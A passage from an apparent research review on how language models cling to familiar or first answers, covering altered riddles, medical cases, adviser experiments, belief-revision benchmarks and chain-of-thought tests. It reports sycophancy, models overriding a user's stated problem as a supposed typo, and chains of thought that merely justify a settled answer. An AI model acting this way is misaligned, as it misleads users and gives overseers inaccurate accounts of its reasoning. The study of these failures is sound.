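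These models could often recognise the new diagnosis when asked about it directly. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had judged the cases while the researchers built the test, and a pair was eligible only if at least two of them agreed that the altered case pointed to the new disease. The errors are therefore less likely to reflect an inability to recognise that disease. But the original cases were also hard. Chen and colleagues had selected cases where the two diseases were almost equally probable, and GPT-5 got only 54.3% of the originals right, probably including some lucky guesses.

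Chen and colleagues argue that stronger prior knowledge makes models more likely to overlook contrary evidence. They cite GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were the most accurate general models on the original cases and had high error rates on the altered ones. But they found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its error rate on the altered cases. In the Qwen3 family, the error rate fell from 54.2% at 14 billion parameters to 43.3% at 235 billion, while in the medical Lingshu family it rose from 36.7% at 7 billion to 54.2% at 32 billion.

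GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive symptom in more than a third of its errors. In about one in seven, it mentioned the symptom but argued it away (22% of the errors in which it mentioned the symptom). Most of the errors therefore seem to come from giving the evidence too little attention rather than from defending the first diagnosis.

### Reasoning models that override the question

The strongest evidence that thinking can make this problem worse comes from Jang and colleagues, who altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 variations on ten classic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model is told that 12 coins are identical and asked which is heavier. A judge model checked whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer reflected the changed condition, and the main score counts only answers that passed this check. The table gives that score for four models with thinking off and on. The mathematics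 column covers problems from the AIME, an American school competition.

| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | Mathematics, off | Mathematics, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3% | 38.3% | 45.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.4% | 58.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 65.9% | 57.8% | 57.0% |

Thinking roughly halved both Qwen3 models' scores on the puzzles but barely changed Gemini's. With thinking off, the larger Qwen3 model did no better or worse on them than the smaller one, so the loss comes from thinking, not size.

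Jang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-32B's thinking early and made it answer. Longer thinking raised its score on the original competition problems but lowered it on the altered ones. On the originals, it scored 31.1% after 2,000 tokens and 75.4% with no limit. On the altered problems, it scored 53.7% after 2,000 tokens, 44.1% after 6,000, 39.8% after 10,000 and 33.3% with no limit. OpenAI's o4-mini showed no such decline on another set of altered problems, where its score rose from 39.1% at low reasoning effort to 53.5% at high effort.

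The choice of score can change which model comes out ahead. On the puzzles, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B beats the reasoning model QwQ-32B by 40.9% to 39.1% when only answers that passed the check count. When all answers count, QwQ leads by 38.4% to 30.2%, because it recognized the changed condition far more often.

Some of the mathematics answers are also wrong. The paper prints six altered mathematics problems as examples, and three have faulty answer keys. One asks which values of *x* satisfy

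(*x*² + 2*x* + 1) ÷ (*x*² − 1) = 2

and the key accepts −1, which would mean dividing by zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value when 1/84 is possible, and the third asks for a minimum that doesn't exist. A model that thinks longer may be more likely to find the right answer to such problems and lose the mark. This can't explain the results on the puzzles, which makes them the better evidence, though they cover only ten puzzle ideas.

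### What has happened with newer models

The effect was still present in 2026, but its size varied widely between models. Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models 30 riddles and 30 altered versions, ten times each. The models answered an average of 84.9% of the originals correctly, but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A group of 100 people did better on the altered versions (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models invented a trick that wasn't needed.

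All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops despite being among the newest. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, and its accuracy across both kinds of riddle was 91%, so it must have solved at least about four fifths of the altered ones. So a recent model can be badly affected or nearly free of the problem.

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used a thinking mode, so their results don't show whether thinking still causes the harm that Jang and colleagues found. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an exception, because it has no setting that turns thinking off completely. Other tests from 2026 give mixed hints. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, Claude Opus with thinking scored 87% on questions that exploit a default assumption, compared with 7% for the much older and smaller GPT-4o mini. But on questions that depend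 on a negation or an exception, GPT-5.4 with thinking had the lowest score, 47%, and GPT-4o mini had the highest, 73%.

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) tested whether models keep to strict constraints, which is a different task but a related skill. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke 61.6% fewer constraints and Gemini 3 Flash broke 40.0% fewer, but both distorted facts slightly more often. This is almost the opposite of overriding the question with a more familiar one, because reasoning made the models follow unusual instructions more closely, sometimes by distorting facts.

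### Strong memories or suspected mistakes

The leading explanation is that models, especially larger ones, have memorised the familiar problem so well that they answer it instead of the altered version. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

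The rival explanation is that the model notices the change but treats it as a mistake, which Jang and colleagues call "input distrust". One of their prompts stated explicitly that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A reasoning model dismissed that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. Milder forms of this behaviour can be sensible. If most people who send a slightly wrong version of a famous riddle have misremembered it, the user probably wants the famous answer, so giving it is a reasonable guess and should not count as entrenchment.

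The memorisation result fits both explanations, because a model can treat a riddle as misquoted only if it has learned the original. Memory alone doesn't explain the results on thinking as easily. Qwen3-32B has learned the same material whether its thinking is on or off, yet it overrides the question far more often with thinking on. Thinking may give the model time to identify the question as a misquotation. Or it may just give the model more room to drift back to the old solution, since in failed attempts the reasoning models' text grew more similar to that solution as it went on.

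Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions as written. Depending on the hint's wording, the model's score on the altered competition problems rose from 33.3% to between 38.2% and 45.3%, which still left more than half of its answers wrong. The best result matches its score with thinking off, so much of the harm from thinking could come from the model suspecting errors in the problem. But the margins of error are seven or eight points, and the hint may have helped just by making the model read more carefully.

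A better test would vary two things separately, namely whether the problem has a famous original and whether the prompt says that the odd wording is deliberate:

| Problem | Nothing said about the wording | Prompt says the wording is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Famous problem with one condition changed | Both explanations predict the old answer | Memory predicts the old answer; suspicion predicts the new one |
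| New problem with an equally odd condition | Memory predicts the right answer; suspicion predicts that the model "corrects" the condition | Both predict the right answer |

The new problems have to be unfamiliar to the model. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered published puzzles from a linguistics competition and found that three frontier models sometimes gave answers that could not have come from the altered text. The models might have memorised the published solutions or relied on patterns from better-known languages. The paper proposes testing these explanations with rewritten puzzles and with new ones in extinct languages.

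The scoring should also accept a response in which the model answers the question as written and adds that the question resembles a famous problem with a different answer. The model has then recognised the familiar problem and still answered the one it was given, and a user who had meant to ask the famous problem but miswrote it would learn of the mistake.

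## Testing whether a model gives up its first answer when challenged

An altered riddle tests an expectation that a model formed in training. The standard test of whether a model sticks to its own earlier answer has two turns. The model answers a question, receives advice or evidence that gives it a reason to reconsider, and answers again. If the tester states how reliable the advice is, Bayes' rule gives the confidence the model should end up with. Comparing that with the model's actual final confidence shows whether it moved too little or too far.

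The first answer normally stays in the model's input during the second turn. A model that repeats it may still rate it the most likely option, or may just be following its own earlier text. To tell which, the tester can use a form of the fresh-copy test, running the second turn once with the first answer visible and once with it blanked out. If the model isn't just following its earlier text, its confidence should be the same both times.

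### Showing and hiding the first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure with questions about the latitude of cities. One question asks whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. If the model picked 25.3, the researchers might tell it in the second prompt that another model, trained on the same data and right 70% of the time, had picked 16.8. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer, and set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. In half of the conditions, they replaced the model's first answer with "xx".

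The study mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The table compares the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule gives. A positive number means the model was too confident.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
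| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When Gemma received no advice and could not see its first answer, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by 21 percentage points, although it gave the model no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma was also less likely to abandon its first answer if it could see it (39.2% of the time) than if the answer was hidden (85.0%).

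The other large error in the table is the loss of confidence when the adviser disagrees and the first answer is hidden. By Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if it is less confident in its own answer than the adviser is accurate. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch below | Usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
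| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually followed an adviser who was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, which is no better than guessing, unless its own confidence was above 0.77. On average, opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.58 times the warranted amount, while agreeing advice raised it by 1.1 times that amount.

The researchers also tested some simpler explanations for the effect of seeing the first answer. Gemma wasn't just copying that answer, because when they replaced its answer to a very easy question (which of two numbers is even) with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time. The bias was about as strong for invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it doesn't depend on the visible answer outweighing knowledge the model recalls from training.

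But the bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. It is odd that Gemma stuck to its own answer but was apparently unaffected by another model's. Its own answer gave it no new information, while the other model's was a second opinion and should probably have had some influence.

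### How one model can make both errors

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in an answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its odds should fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 1.7 to 1

which is a confidence of 63%, a drop of 17 points. Applying the average effects to this case gives a rough idea of what happens instead. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that Gemma overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.0 when its answer was visible, after allowing for the boost from seeing it.

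| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Loss from opposing advice | 2.58 × 17 = 44 points | 2.0 × 17 = 34 points |
| Gain from seeing its own answer | none | 21 points |
| Final confidence | 36% | 67% |

Gemma drops an answer that it should keep when that answer is hidden from it. When it can see the answer, its confidence ends up within four points of the right level because its two errors nearly cancel, so a tester who ran only this ordinary version would conclude that Gemma weighs advice fairly well.

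The same model can therefore look stubborn or pliable depending on what follows its first answer. When nothing follows, only its attachment to that answer matters, but its overreaction to a strong objection can outweigh that attachment. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model with these effects to Gemma's answers on difficult trivia questions, and it also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics. In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, they reported both effects across a range of models.

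### What changed with size and reasoning training

The researchers ran smaller versions of the experiment on other models. These are the shares of first answers that each one changed after opposing advice:

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible | Overweighting of opposing advice (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
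| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available |

Model size made little difference to how attached the models were to their own answers. Both Gemma models became about 20 points more confident when they could see their own answer. The larger one overweighted opposing advice more, but this is measured as a ratio, which can be inflated by questions where the warranted change was tiny.

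The comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview is more interesting because both answered the same harder set of questions and got about 78% right at first. When its first answer was visible, o1-preview, the reasoning model, kept it far more often than GPT-4o did. This could mean that reasoning training increases attachment to a first answer. It may also be an improvement, since GPT-4o gave way much too readily and ended up 25 points less confident than it should have been. The researchers couldn't obtain confidence values for o1-preview to check this, and they tested it on only 150 questions per condition.

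The paper lists a fifth model as DeepSeek R1, but the file it names is an ordinary chat model with 7 billion parameters. That model didn't follow the advice at all, so its results aren't evidence about reasoning. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) supports the first effect more broadly, with 19 models that may favour their initial choices when judging.

### Updating on clinical findings

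Medical evidence rarely comes with a stated accuracy, so a test of clinical updating has to use expert judgement as its standard. In a script concordance test, the test-taker reads a short case with a possible diagnosis, then a new finding, and judges how much the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. For example, if a doctor suspects a blood clot in a patient's lung, learning that an old X-ray of the patient's ankle was normal should not change the likelihood of a clot.

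McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 such questions in *NEJM AI* in 2025 and tested ten models on it. PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, gives scores for five of them:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | reasoning | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | reasoning | 52.1% |

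The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, calls it surprising that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, since o1-preview usually does better on medical tests.

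The reasoning models lost marks partly by choosing extreme ratings too often, including for findings that should have changed nothing, which is the opposite of entrenchment. According to the ICT&health article *AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy also concluded that models fail to update when a patient's information changes. The overall score can't show which failure is more common, because it penalises any departure from the experts. The question also supplied the diagnosis, so the models hadn't committed themselves to one.

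The scores do not consistently rise or fall with capability. Three of the four reasoning models in the table scored below GPT-4o, but the highest score belongs to o3, a newer reasoning model from the same company. In a small test of thinking time, prompting GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised its score on a standard medical exam from 86.4% to 93.0%. Its score on the public script concordance questions fell from 77.7% to 74.7%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The extra reasoning made its ratings more extreme, so if it did any harm, it was by making the model overreact.

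### Correcting earlier evidence

A harder challenge is to tell a model that something it relied on was false. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the BeliefTrack benchmark. In one of its two tasks, the model sees a list of possible rules and a series of number triples, each labelled by whether it fits a hidden rule. After each triple, the model lists the rules that are still possible.

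Suppose the candidate rules are "the numbers ascend", "the sum is over 10" and "the range is at most 5". The triple (2, 4, 6) is labelled as fitting the hidden rule, and it satisfies all three candidates. The triple (1, 2, 9) is then labelled as not fitting. It satisfies the first two candidates but breaks the range rule, so only the range rule remains possible. Several turns later, the label is corrected to say that (1, 2, 9) does fit, and the model has to drop the range rule and restore the other two. The second task has the same structure, with electrical faults as the candidates and meter readings as the evidence.

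Xu and colleagues measured how often models failed to keep the right list when nothing relevant had changed, how often they failed to revise it after a correction, and how often an irrelevant remark led them astray. They also trained versions of both models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for lists that matched the evidence. These are the failure rates on the rule task:

| Model | Failed to keep | Failed to revise | Misled by a remark |
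|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 0.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |

The scoring is strict, because each test ran three times and counted as failed if any run failed. If the runs were independent, a 60% failure rate would mean that about 26% of single runs failed. A failure to revise also isn't necessarily entrenchment, because any wrong list after the correction counts, even if it differs from the old one. Still, when the researchers asked the untrained models to rank all the candidates, those the correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom. Failures also became more common as the delay between the bad evidence and its correction grew.

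Qwen3.5-9B is newer and slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B and was trained to think before answering, so its advantage can't be credited to any one of these differences. The older model failed at nearly everything, which suggests that it couldn't do the task, not that it clung to old conclusions. The effect of the training is much clearer. It cut the older model's failures to revise to 2% on rules, from 98%, and to 28.3% on circuits, which it hadn't practiced. The model's scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed. A model can therefore become far better at revising its conclusions without becoming more capable in general. By contrast, a prompt explaining how to maintain the list raised Qwen3.5-9B's failures to revise from 60% to 69%.

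*AGM-Bench* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones more directly. It tests seven models on 2,400 logic problems, using a standard set of rules for rational changes of belief. All seven tended to retain retracted information over repeated revisions. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision, but their performance fell faster over a series of revisions. Reasoning training may help with one correction but hurt over a long exchange, and a two-turn test would not detect the harm.

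### Moving without good reason

In other experiments, models changed their answers on almost no evidence. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)" to multiple-choice questions. They tested three small reasoning models (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3, with 2 to 4 billion parameters) and compared hundreds of runs with and without each hint. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average, enough to raise an option's probability from 50% to about 88%. Hints from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.44, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 61%.

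The researchers then stated how often the source was right. On a four-option question, a source with accuracy *r* should shift the log-odds by

ln(3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*))

The warranted shift towards the hint is zero when the source's stated accuracy is 25%, which is chance, and negative below that. Both models moved towards the hint even when the prompt gave its source an accuracy of zero. Between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, the warranted shift grows by 5.89, but the actual shift grew by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. So the models gave too much weight to the hint and too little to its reliability. All three models are small, and the study doesn't show how the effect changes with capability. The hint also came with the question, before the model had given a first answer.

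Longer exchanges can also change a model's views. In an experiment from November 2025, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and Grok 4's political views shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. The models' choices of tools in related tasks moved in the same direction as their stated beliefs. These questions often have no agreed answer, so some of the change may have been a reasonable response to new arguments. The two models also went through different conversations, so their results can't be compared by capability.

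A University of Arizona study of seven older models used false statements, which are easier to judge. According to *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026), GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation that a user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting a false statement in the same conversation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came out as the most persuadable, but mostly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic answers.

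Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they had a second chance, but a model that gives up its answer whenever it is challenged would do the same.

The oldest model in the Arizona study was the weakest, and Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that the smallest of the six models in their persuasion tests was extremely compliant. Both results suggest that better models resist pressure more, but neither shows why. The cause is hard to isolate because, according to a decomposition by De Marez and colleagues that Guo and colleagues cite, how often a model flips its answers depends on both how strongly it favoured the truth beforehand and how easily it gives way.

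### Assumptions that persist through a conversation

Later messages can make the first answer obsolete even if nobody challenges it. Suppose a user asks for a program to sort customer records, and the model writes one that assumes the records fit in memory. Three messages later, the user mentions that there are two billion records. A sound response is to start again with a different design, but the model may instead patch its original program.

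*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that all 15 models it tested, including the strongest available in early 2025, did worse when tasks arrived piece by piece. Each model's best runs got only somewhat worse, but its results varied much more from run to run, and this drop in reliability accounted for most of the loss. One would expect this pattern if some runs begin with a lucky guess about the missing details while others begin with a bad guess and never recover.

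*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models do worse in multi-turn conversations because of a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, even though the models are able to do the task. It reports that a method aimed at this misunderstanding significantly reduces the loss in performance across a range of models.

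Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models do worse when a task arrives in pieces. To address this, they use two copies of the same model, training a student that sees the task in pieces to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher that sees it all at once. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, when given tasks in pieces, kept 92 to 100% of their performance on complete tasks. The teacher was no more capable than the student, so the student had lacked skill in handling conversation. As with BeliefTrack, targeted training fixed a weakness in small models that larger, more capable models still have.

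Neither study shows how much of the loss comes from entrenchment, because a model that answers too soon and a model that won't abandon its answer would both do badly. A tester could separate them by telling the model to reply only "noted" until the last piece arrives. If performance recovers, the early answers caused the loss. Otherwise, the model has trouble assembling the pieces even when it hasn't answered early.

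### Whether sycophancy hides entrenchment

In many tests, a user challenges the model's first answer. Models are prone to sycophancy, which means choosing or changing an answer to agree with the user. A model that gives up a wrong answer may therefore have weighed the evidence, or it may have deferred to the user.

A model's tendency to agree with users can hide its attachment to its first answer. Suppose a model holds a wrong answer with log-odds of 1.5, a confidence of 82%. It then reads evidence that should lower the log-odds to −0.5, so it should switch. Attachment to its own answer adds 1, which leaves the log-odds at +0.5, so the model keeps the wrong answer. But if a user presents the same evidence as an objection, the model's tendency to agree lowers the log-odds by another 1.5, to −1.0, and it switches. The test then counts the switch as a successful correction.

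Now suppose developers train the next generation to be less sycophantic, so that the user's objection takes off only 0.3. The model ends at +0.2 and keeps the wrong answer. It looks more entrenched than its predecessor, though it is equally attached to its first answer. This could easily distort comparisons between model generations, and between model sizes if larger models are less compliant.

Reporting the correction rate and the wrongful change rate separately doesn't solve this problem. Sycophancy makes a model more likely to change its answer and attachment makes it less likely, whether the answer is right or wrong. A model with strong forms of both could therefore have the same two rates as a model with neither.

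GPT-4o showed this kind of masking in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. After opposing advice, it changed 83.8% of its visible answers and 87.9% of its hidden ones, which alone would suggest that it had almost no attachment to its answers. With no advice, it changed 0.7% of the visible answers and 35.2% of the hidden ones. This much larger gap shows that the model was attached to its answers and that its overreaction to disagreement masked the attachment. The disagreement came from another model rather than a user, and Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy fully explains the overreaction, since a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement. But a user's objection could mask attachment in the same way.

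So sycophancy hides entrenchment in at least some models, and a test in which only the user objects can't measure how much. The contrary evidence should come from a source the model has no reason to please, such as a log file or a program's output. It also helps if the user agrees with the model's wrong answer while the log contradicts it. A model that switches has then followed the evidence against both its own answer and the user. If it doesn't switch, the tester can repeat the trial without the user's comment to see whether the model's first answer or the user's agreement kept it from switching.

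## Testing whether a chain of thought only defends its starting point

A model that writes a chain of thought before answering can reconsider even when nobody challenges it. Sometimes it works out the answer in that text, but sometimes it has already settled on an answer and uses the text to justify it. A reader often can't tell which happened, because both kinds of text can be fluent and reach the same answer. Researchers have therefore tracked how a model's expressed belief changes as it writes, asked for its answer before it has finished, and planted mistakes to see whether it recovers.

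### Why a rational change of belief can't be predicted

If you can predict that tomorrow's evidence will make you more confident, you should already be more confident today. So a rational reasoner can expect to change its mind, but it can't predict the average direction of the change.

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a model was 90% sure that a fault was in the network code, and a negative test result lowered that belief to 0.6. Before the test, the chance of a negative result is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. The chance of a positive result is 0.85, and that would raise the belief to 0.953. The average final belief is

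0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.953 = 0.9

which is where the model started. A large fall is possible and a small rise is likely, and the two balance exactly. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

*Martingale Score*, by He, Qiu and colleagues, turns the property into a test. For each of many questions, let *p* be the model's starting belief and *d* the change in that belief. The researchers fit a straight line that predicts *d* from *p*. Its slope is

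slope = covariance of *p* and *d* ÷ variance of *p*

The covariance is the average of *p* × *d* minus the product of the averages of *p* and *d*. For a rational reasoner, *d* averages zero at every value of *p*, so both terms are zero, and so is the slope. This slope is the Martingale Score, and a positive score means high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs to fall further.

Suppose a model's beliefs on four questions change like this:

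| Starting belief | Final belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The starting beliefs average 0.5 and the changes average zero. Multiplying each belief's distance from 0.5 by its change and adding the results gives 0.018 + 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.018 = 0.04. The squared distances add up to 0.2, so the slope is 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2. Each belief has moved away from 0.5 by a fifth of its original distance.

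### What the score shows about current methods of reasoning

He et al. gave six models three kinds of yes-or-no question: forecasting questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, questions about opinions posted for debate on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and questions about whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models answered with no system prompt (standing instructions), with a prompt to think critically, or with a prompt to argue only for their existing belief.

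The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt in which the model wrote a chain of thought. The three exceptions all came from paper reviews with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, which is odd because that prompt should have raised the score. The critical-thinking prompt barely changed the average score across all the settings, which was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no prompt. Having two copies of a model debate each other did reduce the score.

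These scores describe a single step of reasoning, so even a small score can add up over several steps. At a score of 0.1 per step, a belief of 0.60 would reach about 0.66 after five steps if nothing else moved it.

In forecasting, higher Martingale Scores were associated with worse predictions. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. On the fitted line for chain-of-thought forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero corresponds to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponds to one above 0.25. The researchers did not establish the same link for paper reviews.

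He and colleagues didn't set out to compare models by capability, but their results include two useful pairs: DeepSeek V3 with its reasoning counterpart R1, and Llama 4 Scout with the larger Maverick. These are the chain-of-thought scores with no system prompt:

| Model | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
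| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (larger) | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |

R1 scores below V3 and Maverick scores below Scout on all three subjects, so both reasoning training and size seem to go with less entrenchment. With the critical-thinking prompt, R1 still scores lower than V3 on every subject, but Maverick scores higher than Scout on two of the three, so only the DeepSeek result holds up well. R1 was also the only model that differed significantly from the rest in the researchers' analysis. Still, one pair of models is weak evidence about reasoning training in general, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored nearly as low as R1 on two subjects and lower on the third.

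### What else can change the slope

A model can also get a positive score by correcting initial probabilities that were too close to 0.5, rather than by defending its starting point. In the worked example, suppose that things the model initially rates at 0.8 happen 86% of the time, those it rates at 0.6 happen 62% of the time, and so on. The reasoning then makes the final beliefs exactly right, but the score is still 0.2.

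Where outcomes are known, a tester can check for this by running the same regression with the outcome (1 or 0) in place of the final belief. This gives the slope the model should have had. If that slope is also about 0.2, the model moved by the right amount, and only a score above that slope suggests entrenchment. In forecasting, timid openings probably don't fully explain the scores, because correcting them should have improved the forecasts, and higher scores went with worse forecasts. This check can't be run on r/ChangeMyView, which has no outcomes.

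Noise has the opposite effect. If a starting belief reads too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. Suppose each starting belief in the example includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true beliefs have a variance of 0.05 and the error adds 0.01, so the expected slope becomes

1.2 × 0.05 ÷ 0.06 − 1 = 0

and an entrenched model looks perfectly rational. Weaker models tend to give noisier answers, so this could make entrenchment seem to grow with capability when it doesn't. Measuring each starting belief twice would show how large the error is, and the tester could then correct the slope.

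Both problems matter here because the beliefs didn't come from the models themselves. GPT-4o, acting as an independent observer, saw each complete chain of thought as a list of steps before giving its own probabilities for the initial belief and for each step. The scores therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o thinks a belief should change during the reasoning. Three other models and two people gave similar probabilities, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. This agreement supports the estimates of the general level of belief, but it doesn't rule out a shared tendency to start near the middle.

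The slope also misses some predictable changes. If every belief rose by 0.1, whatever its starting value, the change would be predictable but the slope would be zero.

### Settling on an answer early

Gai, Zeng and colleagues tested this more directly in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They cut finished chains of thought at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of their length. At each point they asked the model several times for its final answer and recorded how often it matched the answer it gave after the full chain. In one example, agreement rose from 12% to 99%, which suggests that the reasoning produced the answer. They use the term "premature confidence" for agreement that is high from the start and stays high.

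They counted a chain as premature if the rank correlation between agreement and position was below 0.4. They also used a second score, a weighted sum of agreement at six points, with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. If agreement rises through 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the score is −0.65. If agreement stays level, the score is zero. A higher score therefore means more premature confidence.

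Chains that settled early contained more flaws. The researchers tested two models with 32 billion parameters on four sets of questions and used another model, o3-mini, to check the reasoning for flaws. On common-sense questions, chains that settled early averaged 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 for those that settled gradually. The difference was proportionally much smaller on graduate-level science (2.78 and 2.50) and on multi-step puzzles (1.14 and 1.05). On the common-sense questions, it also appeared among chains that reached the correct answer, so wrong answers don't fully explain it.

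Some of the flaws the auditor marked may not be real. The paper's main illustration is a question about what ideas James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, would *not* like. The model wrote that he would probably favour a "control model" and then chose "manual". The auditor marked this as a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning, but rejecting the option James would favour is consistent with the question.

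Among the three base Qwen3 models, premature confidence rose with size at every threshold Gai and colleagues tried, and also when they counted only correct answers. After reinforcement learning on science questions, the second score still rose with size, from −0.033 at 1.7 billion parameters to −0.012 at 4 billion and +0.031 at 8 billion. The positive value means that the largest model agreed with the target answer slightly more often early in the chain than late, so on average its reasoning wasn't helping.

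### Already knowing the answer

Larger models may settle on an answer earlier just because they know more chemistry. Looking only at questions the model answered correctly doesn't rule this out, since those are the answers it is most likely to have known already.

The same ambiguity goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the test of cutting a chain short. A 175-billion-parameter model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chain changed its answer less than 10% of the time on easy school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Without a chain, the model got 96% of the science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems. The other six sets fall between these two, in almost the order one would expect from the model's accuracy without a chain.

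Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by asking each question with and without a chain. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They had predicted this because a larger model may be able to answer confidently without reasoning. They confirmed the pattern on addition problems, where answers changed less often in larger models and, for a given model, on easier sums. Models below 13 billion parameters often changed their answers less than the 13-billion one, probably because they couldn't make good use of a chain.

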